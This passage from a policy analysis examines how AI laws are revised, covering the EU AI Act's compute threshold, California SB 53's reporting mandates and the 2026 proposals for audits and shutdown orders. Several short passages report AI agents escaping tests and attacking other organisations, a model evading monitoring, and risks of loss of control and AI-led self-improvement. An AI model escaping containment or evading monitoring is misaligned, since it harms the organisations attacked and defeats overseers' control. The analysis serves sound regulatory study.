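According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission, the EU's executive, "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend this threshold. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power granted by the EU's two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council. Article 51 requires an amendment only "when necessary" and sets no deadline, so the Commission largely decides when to act.

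European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus law that revised the AI Act, restates most of the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and drafts the act. Nobody else can start the process.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament can block the act by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority.
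4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

In California, a recommendation has no effect unless the legislature acts on it, whereas in the EU, a new threshold set by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

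The Commission can also designate an individual model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Under the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may alert the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

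Individual designation makes an outdated threshold less dangerous. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 3 x 10^25 turned out to give expert help with nerve agents. The presumption would no longer cover the model, but the Commission could still designate it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes a similar power, so most of their duties don't apply to a model below their threshold, however dangerous it proves.

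The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of Article 51 dated 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a press report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He wrote that tens of models would soon pass a threshold based on 2023 technology. An update that addressed this would probably raise the threshold, so the first use of the power to update it might reduce the number of models covered.

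No alert from the panel appears to have become public. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the meeting, in Brussels, as the panel's first in person. The Commission also has much to write besides a new threshold. A tally on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 39 pieces of secondary legislation and guidance under the AI Act, and 18 evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031.

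### The EU's first yearly review

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the AI Act also requires the Commission to assess two lists every year: the AI practices that the act bans and the uses it treats as high-risk, such as hiring and policing. A broader evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The yearly review does not cover the compute threshold.

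The European Commission published the first yearly report, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the act entered into force. Officials consulted member states, collected 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others, and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents, examining about 30% of them in detail. The incident data ended in May 2025, so it was nearly a year old when the report came out.

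The report identified one potential gap in the bans, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also listed several subjects to monitor, including therapy chatbots and AI-assisted fraud. Most member states that responded thought it was too early to change either list, because the bans had only just begun to apply and the high-risk duties did not apply yet. A yearly review can come too soon to reveal anything about the rules, and California's first reports, due when SB 53 is a year old, may have the same problem.

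The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act if the use falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Only new legislation can change the bans. Parliament and the Council passed bans on both kinds of sexual material in the omnibus law of 8 July 2026. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act* dates the outline agreement on the omnibus to 7 May, 13 days before the Commission's report, so the report probably didn't cause the bans, though the evidence behind it may have helped.

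### Rules that expire

California law sets an expiry date, often four years away, for many of the boards that license professions such as nursing. Before that date, the board reports on its performance, legislative committees hold a hearing, and legislators draft a bill to extend the board, usually with changes to the law it administers. Legislators who want to keep the board have to pass a bill, so anyone with a proposed improvement has a bill to attach it to.

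Texas has reviewed most of its state agencies in this way since 1977. Its Sunset Advisory Commission reports that legislators have adopted about 80% of its recommendations and abolished around 40 agencies outright. The adoption rate is similar to the one the NTSB claims and needs similar caution, because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who have good reason to recommend what their colleagues will accept.

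Expiry can also remove a rule that most people want to keep. California's law on private colleges lapsed in 2007 because legislators and Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had not agreed on a replacement, and the new law took effect only in 2010. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

An expiry date would be especially risky for SB 53. Opponents could end the law by blocking one renewal bill or persuading the governor to veto it. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a court might also treat a renewed SB 53 as one of the "new" state obligations that the bill would bar. Drafters could instead put the expiry date on an exemption, so that inaction would broaden the law. For example, if the $500 million revenue test expired in 2030 and legislators did not renew it, the law would extend to smaller companies.

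### New statutes in Europe and Illinois

A revision can loosen rules, as the EU's omnibus law did by delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties were due to apply. For uses such as hiring and policing, they will start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

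The European Union said it postponed the date because neither the technical standards companies needed nor the national authorities meant to supervise those companies were ready on time. Enforcing the original date could have left companies with duties they had no agreed way to meet.

For some systems, however, the delay amounts to a lasting exemption. The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

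The omnibus also withdrew some of the Commission's powers to write detailed rules, so an agency may lose a power it has today. But not all the changes favoured industry, since the AI Office gained the power to inspect the premises of certain AI companies and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The omnibus kept the Commission's power over the compute threshold and did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

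Illinois used new legislation to go further than California and New York. SB 315, a frontier AI law signed in July 2026, requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York's DFS office probably cannot impose one by rule.

Illinois was able to require audits in SB 315 because it had two existing statutes to build on and enough legislators who wanted audits, not because of a review clause. When the bill became law, California's first reports were still more than five months away, and New York's were almost a year and a half away. If other states can see the audit findings, they could get evidence that SB 53's reports will lack, such as how often an outsider finds a fault that the developer missed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop those states from copying the audit requirement.

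### Objections to stronger mechanisms

Companies can reasonably complain that they cannot plan around a rule that an agency may change. A developer might spend a year preparing and training a model and find at release that a new threshold covers it. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act's use of so flexible a term as "systemic risk" turns uncertainty about powerful models into a permanent legal category. This criticism applies more to case-by-case designation than to changes in the compute figure. A new number is as clear as the old one, and an agency can announce it a year ahead or exempt training runs that have already begun. Leaving the number to legislators does not make it stable either, as the EU's last-minute postponement showed.

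A second worry is democratic control, since unelected officials would decide which companies the law covers. The EU lets either of its legislative bodies block a change or revoke the power to make changes. American legislatures cannot simply copy this. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a clause that let one chamber of Congress veto an executive decision, and several state courts have ruled similarly on their own legislatures. A state legislature can still pass a statute that overrides a regulation, although the governor may veto it. It can also limit the agency's power in advance, for example by allowing it to move the compute threshold only between 10^25 and 10^27 operations.

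Agencies are also open to pressure from the companies they regulate, which have most of the technical knowledge and can offer officials well-paid jobs. But keeping decisions with legislators does not avoid this pressure, as the amendments that narrowed SB 53 showed.

Pressure on an agency may lead it to do nothing, which is harder to notice than a weak rule. When the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, researchers and civil society groups were already urging it to use that power "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). President Trump had just warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google €890 million under a different law. An agency under that kind of pressure can leave a threshold alone for years without announcing any decision. Legislators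 could make this harder by requiring the agency each year to either update the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

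## What reports to legislatures have led to before

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require agencies to report to legislators, who are free to ignore the reports. California's legislature has ordered hundreds of other reports on the same terms, and agencies file many of them late or not at all. Reports that led to binding rules have usually helped a legislator who already had a bill or reached a regulator who could act without new legislation.

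### How a report reaches California's legislators

SB 53's reports go to the legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code. An agency must send electronic copies to the Assembly's Chief Clerk, the Senate's Secretary and the Legislative Counsel, who is the legislature's lawyer, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795*. Legislative Data Center's *Filing Reports* explains that this takes three emails. The agency also sends every legislator a summary of no more than one page, and legislators get the full report only if they ask for it.

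Most of California's 120 legislators will receive the Department of Technology's advice as a single page covering three definitions. If the Department has to choose between estimates of how fast training methods are improving, there may not be room on that page to explain its choice.

Section 9795 also requires a state agency to post its report on its website, so the public should be able to read the yearly incident summary and the Attorney General's report on covered employees, even though SB 53 does not itself order their publication.

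The Chief Clerk passes each report to a committee. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) for May lists more than 60 reports that arrived by the 26th. The clerk sent a Department of Technology report on computer security to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That committee also examined SB 53, so the Department's advice on definitions may well go there too. Section 9795 does not require a committee to discuss a report or hold a hearing on it.

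### Late and missing reports

CalMatters (2024) compared the reports due from agencies with those the Legislative Counsel had received. Of the 867 reports due between 1 January and 9 December 2024, agencies had filed 138, only 70 of them on time (8% of those due). In the year to February 2024, agencies had failed to file about 70% of roughly 1,100 reports.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but not filed them properly, and nobody knew how many reports this affected. But even if agencies had completed half of the 729 missing reports, 42% of the total would still have been missing. The count also does not show whether the missing reports were major reviews or only minor accounts.

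The Assembly's lists give some idea of the delays. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly received the 2022 report on a state programme that screens women for breast and cervical cancer, and the programme's figures for the second half of 2023. The list does not give due dates, so it does not show exactly how late either report was.

Late reports are less useful to legislators. In 2023 the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, complained about overdue reports on wildfire and forest spending. One of its analysts said it was hard to hold an effective oversight hearing without them. Section 9795 sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Asked about the missing reports, Governor Newsom's spokesperson told CalMatters that departments worked with the legislature to "prioritize the high volume of required reports".

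The Department of Technology had to give legislators a report on AI, an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, by 1 January 2026, but released it in June. If its first SB 53 report were as late, it would appear in June 2027, about four months after the legislature's usual deadline for introducing bills. Legislators could still add a recommendation to an existing bill, but they would have only about three months before the session ended for the year.

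### Whether a court can order an overdue report

The California Law Revision Commission's *Obsolete Reporting Requirements* (2002) calls a reporting requirement "still enforceable" after an agency misses its deadline. The Commission, a state body that proposes improvements to state law, listed more than 270 statutory sections with outdated reporting rules. It left out requirements with deadlines of 2000 or later because agencies were more likely to still owe those reports.

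The usual way to enforce such a duty in California is a writ of mandate, a court order requiring an official to do something the law gives them no choice about. Under SB 53, the Department "shall" submit its recommendations by a set date, so a judge could probably order it to submit them. A person who sues normally needs a direct interest in the outcome, but California courts relax this rule when the suit seeks to enforce an important public duty.

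A court would be much less willing to judge the report's quality than to enforce its deadline. Two federal cases illustrate the difference, though they do not bind California's courts on California law. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), a judge ordered the federal government to produce an overdue climate assessment that Congress required at least every four years. The government published it in May 2008. But in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to decide whether a report to Congress about migration to Pacific islands was adequate, because the report had no legal consequences and Congress could judge it for itself.

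A thin report that recommended no changes would therefore probably satisfy a court. The next yearly report might also come due before a lawsuit ended. Legislators have quicker remedies, such as questioning the Department's director at a budget hearing.

### Whether SB 53's reports expire

California has a general rule against permanent report mandates. California Legislature's *AB 1585* (2010) introduced it as section 10231.5 of the Government Code. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, a bill that orders a state agency to report to the legislature must include a clause ending that duty within four years of taking effect. (For reports due every four years or less often, the four years run from the due date.)

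The section sets rules for what legislators put in their bills. The Legislative Counsel must draft the expiry clause unless the person requesting the bill says otherwise. *Automatic Repeal of State Agency Reports* (Micheli, 2025) describes this as an automatic repeal, but the section does not itself repeal anything.

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, has no expiry clause for its yearly reports and does not mention section 10231.5. Some other statutes expressly set that section aside. For example, the board that oversees digging near buried pipes and cables must report every year "Notwithstanding Section 10231.5", according to FindLaw. The lack of similar wording in SB 53 might be an oversight. Even so, a court would be unlikely to add an expiry date that legislators left out, because SB 53 is the later statute and requires reports "annually thereafter". The State of California register gives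 no end date for the Department's report and lists due dates up to 2039.

If the four-year rule had applied, the duty would have ended by 1 January 2030, the day the fourth report is due. The extra years matter if any one report is unlikely to change the law. Suppose each had a 5% chance, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of the first three would succeed is

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%,

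while for the 13 reports due by 2039 it is

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the real chances are not independent from year to year, because legislators who ignore a recommendation in 2027 may have the same reasons to ignore it in 2028. But a yearly report makes it more likely that legislators will have recent advice when an accident or a new model makes them want it.

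### Why legislatures ask for reports

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups find problems and complain.

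McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer "fire alarm" oversight, in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, in which they look for problems themselves. A legislator on patrol spends much of her time on things nobody has complained about, and voters give her little credit for it. If she waits for complaints, other people do most of the searching, and she can take credit for helping them. The argument is about legislators' incentives, not what reports achieve, but it would explain why a routine report goes unread when no constituents are angry about its subject.

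In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, SB 53's yearly reports are a kind of patrol, while its whistleblower rules and the public's right to report incidents are more like fire alarms. But these whistleblower and incident reports go to the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services, and legislators may hear nothing specific. Fire alarms also depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong. Patients usually know when a hospital closes, but people outside an AI company may never learn that one of its models evaded monitoring. Patrols may therefore matter more for AI than their argument suggests.

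Legislators sometimes order a report to postpone a decision or settle a dispute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53's report on definitions, which replaced the Attorney General's rulemaking power, was partly a concession to the bill's opponents. Legislators who preferred the report may not welcome advice to restore the rulemaking power.

### Counting the recommendations that became law

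By the California Law Revision Commission's own count, legislators have enacted more than 90% of its recommendations at least in part, largely because of how it works. Legislators choose its subjects, which are mostly technical. The commission publishes a draft, asks for objections and then gives legislators the finished text of a bill. For its 2002 proposal, it asked agencies which reporting rules to keep and gave them about three months to answer.

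The Department of Technology could copy part of this method by attaching draft statutory language to its recommendations, which SB 53 does not forbid. A new definition of "frontier model" might take only a few lines. Drafting it would save a legislator some work but would not remove opposition from the companies it would cover.

*Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), by the political scientist Jordan Tama, compares several dozen American commissions on national security by whether officials adopted their main proposals. Commissions created after a crisis had more influence than others.

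This finding is only weak evidence about yearly agency reports. Well-known former officials often sit on national security commissions and promote their proposals afterwards, which the staff of a state technology department are unlikely to do. The crisis might also have led to the same reforms without a commission. The Law Revision Commission's figure has a similar weakness, since legislators might have fixed some of the same technical problems anyway.

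### The inventory that found no high-risk systems

The Department of Technology's inventory was nearly worthless at first but later improved. Assembly Bill 302, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, became law in October 2023 with support from civil rights and privacy groups. It requires the Department to report every year on automated systems that help state agencies make important decisions about people, such as those on housing, jobs or criminal justice.

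The California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies for the first inventory. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) states that 198 replied and none reported a high-risk system. Journalists doubted that there were none. The corrections department was already using software to predict whether prisoners would reoffend. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the state's employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. State agencies were also adopting new AI tools for tasks such as traffic safety and tax advice, according to CalMatters (2025).

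Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, two researchers who study technology and privacy, got the Department's data through a public records request. In CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to* (2026), they describe a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency, and no sign that the Department had inquired further.

The second inventory was better. In California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), the Department lists six systems in use:

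- three that the corrections department uses to assess prisoners and people on parole
- two at California State University, one that monitors remote exams and one that detects AI-written work
- one that looks for fraud in unemployment claims

The longer inventory also lists a system in development and a discontinued trial. COMPAS, one of the corrections tools it lists, had been in use for at least a decade, so it should have been in the first inventory. The Department attributed the longer list to closer checking, including meetings with agencies.

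It held those meetings only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system, so an agency that wrongly answered "no" faced no questions, though it could correct its answer. Six agencies changed their answers from "yes" to "no". Copeland and Glaberson name two more systems that they think belonged on the list, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people.

The Department also appears to have read the law narrowly. It noted that the six subjects named in the definition leave out areas such as tax. But the law covers decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect", and it lists the six subjects after the word "including", which normally means that a list is incomplete.

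AB 302's reports have not yet led to limits on these systems. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 719 cited the empty first inventory, but would only extend the yearly reports from 2029 to 2032. By January 2026, it had passed two Senate committees without a vote against it (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 719*, 2026). A stronger bill, SB 1248, would have stopped state employees from basing decisions solely on an automated system. It died in the appropriations process in May 2026, a month before the Department released the second inventory. If the Department had met its January deadline, supporters of SB 1248 could have cited the six systems in that inventory, though that might not have saved the bill.

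AB 302 does not give the Department power to restrict the systems it finds. In 2024 legislators passed a bill that would have required the Department to write binding standards for buying such systems, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

SB 53's incident summary also depends on self-reporting, and its mistakes will be harder for critics to expose. Reporters could challenge the empty inventory because they already knew about some of the systems, and researchers could request the data behind it. But the California Public Records Act does not give either group access to developers' incident reports.

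### Collision reports from self-driving cars

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report collisions to a regulator with real power, the Department of Motor Vehicles. In 2012 legislators passed SB 1298, by State Senator Alex Padilla, which ordered the department to regulate the cars. The department's rules took effect in 2014 and require companies to report, within 10 days, any collision that causes injury or property damage. The department publishes these reports with the company's name.

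On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It needed no new law because its rules already let it suspend permits when it considered the cars unsafe.

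Mandatory reporting did not work perfectly even here. The department said that Cruise had shown it video that stopped before the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. The department's power to suspend permits once it knew what had happened was the deciding factor.

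SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power. The Office of Emergency Services could send an alarming incident report to legislators or other officials, but it could not suspend the developer's right to train or release models.

A regulator's power can also become an argument against new legislation. In September 2023, ten days before the Cruise crash, Newsom vetoed a bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. He said existing law already gave the state enough authority to regulate the trucks. If legislators give the DFS office more power, a governor of New York might later make the same argument against a new bill.

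### The report that shaped SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* influenced a law more quickly than any other report discussed here. The working group published the final version in June 2025, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July, and Newsom signed it in September. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) says the law "largely adopts" the group's recommendations. The office of the Governor of California (2025) said SB 53 built on the report, and the statute's findings cite it.

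The report had unusual political advantages. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, so the main obstacle was the governor. Newsom had asked for the report after vetoing that bill, not after an accident. Because he had requested it himself, it was awkward for him to reject a new bill based on its advice. Wiener also had a bill ready, SB 53, which he had introduced in January on narrower subjects.

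The report probably affected what SB 53 covers more than how strict it is. It supported transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are all in the law. It also favoured independent assessment of AI companies and called for ways to keep thresholds current, but legislators dropped the planned audits and replaced the power to update definitions with yearly advice.

SB 53's reports will start with fewer advantages than the working group's report had. The working group could discuss all of frontier AI policy, while the Department of Technology has to advise on three definitions. The governor also publicly promised to work on a new law with the working group's help, and no governor has made a similar promise about the Department's report.

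### A tax report that changed nothing

In 2008 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger also asked experts for advice, creating the Commission on the 21st Century Economy to recommend a more stable tax system for California, whose revenue depended heavily on a few rich taxpayers. In September 2009 the commission proposed a flatter income tax and a new tax on businesses, which would replace the state's corporation tax and most of its sales tax. Schwarzenegger urged legislators to adopt the plan, but none of its main proposals became law.

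The commission had the governor's support and a crisis to respond to, since the state was struggling with one of the worst deficits in its history. But it lacked a strong sponsor in the legislature, and several of its own members refused to endorse the plan. The proposals created determined opponents because they would have raised taxes on some people and lowered them on others. Raising taxes in California also requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, while a bill like SB 53 needs only a simple majority.

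### Whether reports delay laws

Critics of report mandates argue that legislators order studies to avoid making rules. Senator John Kennedy made this argument in September 2026 when he refused a study committee in place of his "kill switch" bill. The history of coal ash, the waste left after power stations burn coal, strongly supports the argument.

In 1980 Congress exempted coal ash from federal rules on hazardous waste until the Environmental Protection Agency had studied it and reported back. The report was due in October 1982, but the agency did not deliver its first major report on coal ash until 1988. In 2000 it decided that some national rules were necessary, but it did not write them. In December 2008 a dike failed at a power station in Kingston, Tennessee, and spilled more than five million cubic yards of wet ash over the surrounding land and into a river. The agency proposed rules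 in 2010. After environmental groups sued, it agreed to a deadline and issued the final rules in December 2014, 32 years after the report was due.

Power companies benefited from delay under the 1980 law because the exemption lasted at least until the agency had reported. SB 53 has no such clause, so legislators can change the compute threshold or the penalties whether or not any agency has reported. Opponents of a change can still argue for waiting for the next report, but the reports are yearly, so that argument should not delay a change for long. Illinois required audits without waiting for a report.

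Copeland and Glaberson make a different criticism, arguing that laws like AB 302 accept from the start that the state may use risky systems, then build an expensive bureaucracy around them, and that reporting makes the systems seem normal. They also describe how New York City's police avoided scrutiny under a surveillance technology law by keeping their policy descriptions vague. Vague disclosure is a danger under SB 53 too. Their criticism of AB 302 would be stronger if a ban had been the likely alternative, but the failure of SB 1248 suggests that it was not.

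The best defence of report mandates is that they give legislators something to use when the public starts paying attention. The political scientist John Kingdon developed this idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and political conditions often develop separately, and that a law becomes possible when they come together in a "policy window", which may close within months. That rarely leaves time to develop a new proposal, so the ones that succeed have usually existed for years.

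Kingdon's argument applies only to reports that contain a usable proposal. If a serious AI accident happened in 2028, legislators could quickly adopt a new definition the Department of Technology had already drafted. A table showing that developers had reported three incidents the year before would help them less, because they would still have to decide how to respond.

### The bias of famous examples

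A list of well-known reports is a poor guide to how often reports lead to laws. When a report leads to a law, the law may cite it, as SB 53 does, and politicians want to share the credit. A report that nobody read is rarely mentioned again. Suppose agencies delivered 1,000 reports and 10 of them led to new laws. If historians wrote about those 10 and two notorious failures, a reader might think that five out of six reports lead to laws, when only 1% do.

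The cases above have this problem too. They drew public attention because of a veto, a crash, a spill, a budget crisis or an embarrassing mistake, and none is typical of the reports the Assembly receives in an ordinary month. Many of those ordinary reports contain accounts or statistics and recommend nothing. Counting them as failures would be unfair in the other direction, since nobody meant them to produce a law.

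A law that follows a report might have passed without it, because legislators often ask for advice on subjects where they already intend to act. Wiener, for example, had been trying to regulate frontier AI for more than a year before the working group published its recommendations.

A fairer study would begin with every report due in one year, such as the 867 that CalMatters counted, and select those that were required to recommend changes to the law. Researchers would follow each recommendation for several years, including those in reports that arrived late. They would also record whether a legislator had proposed the same change before the report came out, and compare the results with those of similar proposals that no report had recommended.

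## How California's 2026 proposals for stronger rules came about

In September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to propose stronger rules for frontier developers. They produced a plan in November, and the legislature could act on it early in 2027. SB 53's yearly reports are not due until 1 January 2027, so this first serious attempt to strengthen the law began without them. The plan also goes far beyond what those reports must consider. But much of it would amend SB 53, so the law itself probably did more to make the plan possible than its review provisions did.

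### Auditing laws and an executive order

Legislators were working on AI auditing well before the incidents of summer 2026, and Newsom has since signed two of their bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

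The version of SB 813 considered in committee would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Minimum standards would test whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and advanced standards would test whether it goes well beyond them. Auditors who met extra criteria could become independent verification organisations and assess systems against the advanced standards. An earlier version of AB 1405 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to let auditors enrol on its website and let the public report misconduct by auditors, according to the California Senate.

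The two laws regulate the supply of auditors, but CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that neither requires a developer to hire one.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September dealt with demand. It gave the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services 59 days, until 16 November, to recommend changes to state law. According to CalMatters, he wanted to know how to:

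- require outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes developers publish
- require a "kill switch"
- widen incident reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

The order also told agencies to implement the two auditing laws faster. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that the order did not itself require a shutdown mechanism.

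CalMatters attributes Newsom's change of mind to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and after Jacob Coxon issued a warning when he left Anthropic. The main ideas, outside audits and a shutdown capability, had both been in SB 1047. Wiener, who wrote that bill, responded to the order by saying he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026".

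### What the agency proposed in November

Newsom released the Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November, two days after its official date. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of science. Their recommendations, like SB 53, cover only catastrophic risk. CalMatters notes that they leave out discrimination, job loss and harm to children.

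The largest change would be to let the state set safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to developers. Under the new plan, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes it, the process would have four steps:

1. The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency.
2. Independent verification organisations, which need a state licence, turn those standards into tests.
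3. They assess a developer's models throughout training, development and deployment, with enough access to do so properly.
4. They give state regulators their findings without redactions.

Accounts differ on who would have to comply. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The wider version would include small start-ups that SB 53 does not cover, and its standards would need to be much simpler to avoid driving many of them out of business.

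The state could revoke a verifier's licence for lack of independence or technical skill. The agency also asks legislators to consider letting officials assign evaluations, so that developers could not choose their own auditors. This would directly address the pressure on auditors to please their clients, but officials would have to know which auditors were competent to test which models. Legislators would have to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

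A surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors would fund CalCompute. If those fees came to $50 million a year, a 5% surcharge would raise $2.5 million, about the estimated cost of the CalCompute study alone. The surcharge would also make each audit more expensive, which would matter little for compulsory audits but might discourage developers from paying for extra ones.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and report more kinds of incident. If a developer discovered falsified activity logs on 3 March 2027, as in the earlier example, a 48-hour limit running from discovery would expire on 5 March, a day before New York's. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection, though that alone would not cover a public warning like Coxon's.

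The agency would also require developers of large AI systems to show that they can shut their models down. If a developer couldn't or wouldn't contain a dangerous model, the state could order a shutdown. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

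Developers might object that the state would be stopping their business without a hearing. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), ruling that federal officials could halt dangerous mining immediately because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The state might also learn of an attack too late to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. If a developer discovered such an attack as it began and took the full 48 hours to report it, the state would have about 12 hours to act. A developer also cannot switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

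The last major proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap that work if it created a material risk of catastrophe.

Compute may be a poor measure of automation. Suppose a developer uses 2% of its compute to run agents that design experiments and 98% to run the experiments. If it counted only the agents' compute, it would disclose 2%, even if no human had chosen any of the experiments. A useful disclosure rule would also have to cover which decisions people still make.

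### Which proposals the reviews could have made

The Department of Technology clearly has the remit to recommend, as it does, that heavy investment in AI research should make a company a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, agrees with this recommendation in a reaction included in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). The change would bring in well-funded start-ups with little revenue, and it fits SB 53's instruction that the definition should cover developers with ample resources.

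The table compares the proposals with the yearly reviews and the CalCompute study. "Outside the mandates" means that SB 53 does not require any agency to consider the proposal, but does not stop officials from suggesting it voluntarily.

| Proposal | Could an SB 53 review have recommended it? | Evidence available to the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat companies that invest heavily in AI research as large frontier developers | Yes, the Department of Technology must advise on this definition | Public spending figures and comments from the Department's consultation |
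| Fund CalCompute | Yes, in the CalCompute study, but only once legislators fund the study | The study's own survey and cost estimate |
| Set state safety standards | Outside the mandates | Developers' published safety frameworks |
| Require checks by licensed verifiers | Outside the mandates | Transparency reports, in which large developers describe the role of outside evaluators |
| Cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours | Outside the mandates | Incident dates, which the Office of Emergency Services can compare with the dates of the reports |
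| Widen the definition of an incident | Outside the mandates | Very little from developers, who need not report events that the current definition misses |
| Protect contractors and former employees | Outside the mandates | Little, since the Attorney General's report need only cover disclosures from covered employees |
| Allow emergency shutdown orders | Outside the mandates | Incident reports, though the form need not ask how a developer contained the model |
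| Limit AI-led AI development | Outside the mandates | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, which no yearly report has to cover |

Even with a mandate to recommend a wider definition of an incident, the Office of Emergency Services would have had to get most of its evidence from journalists, the affected companies and the developers' own public statements.

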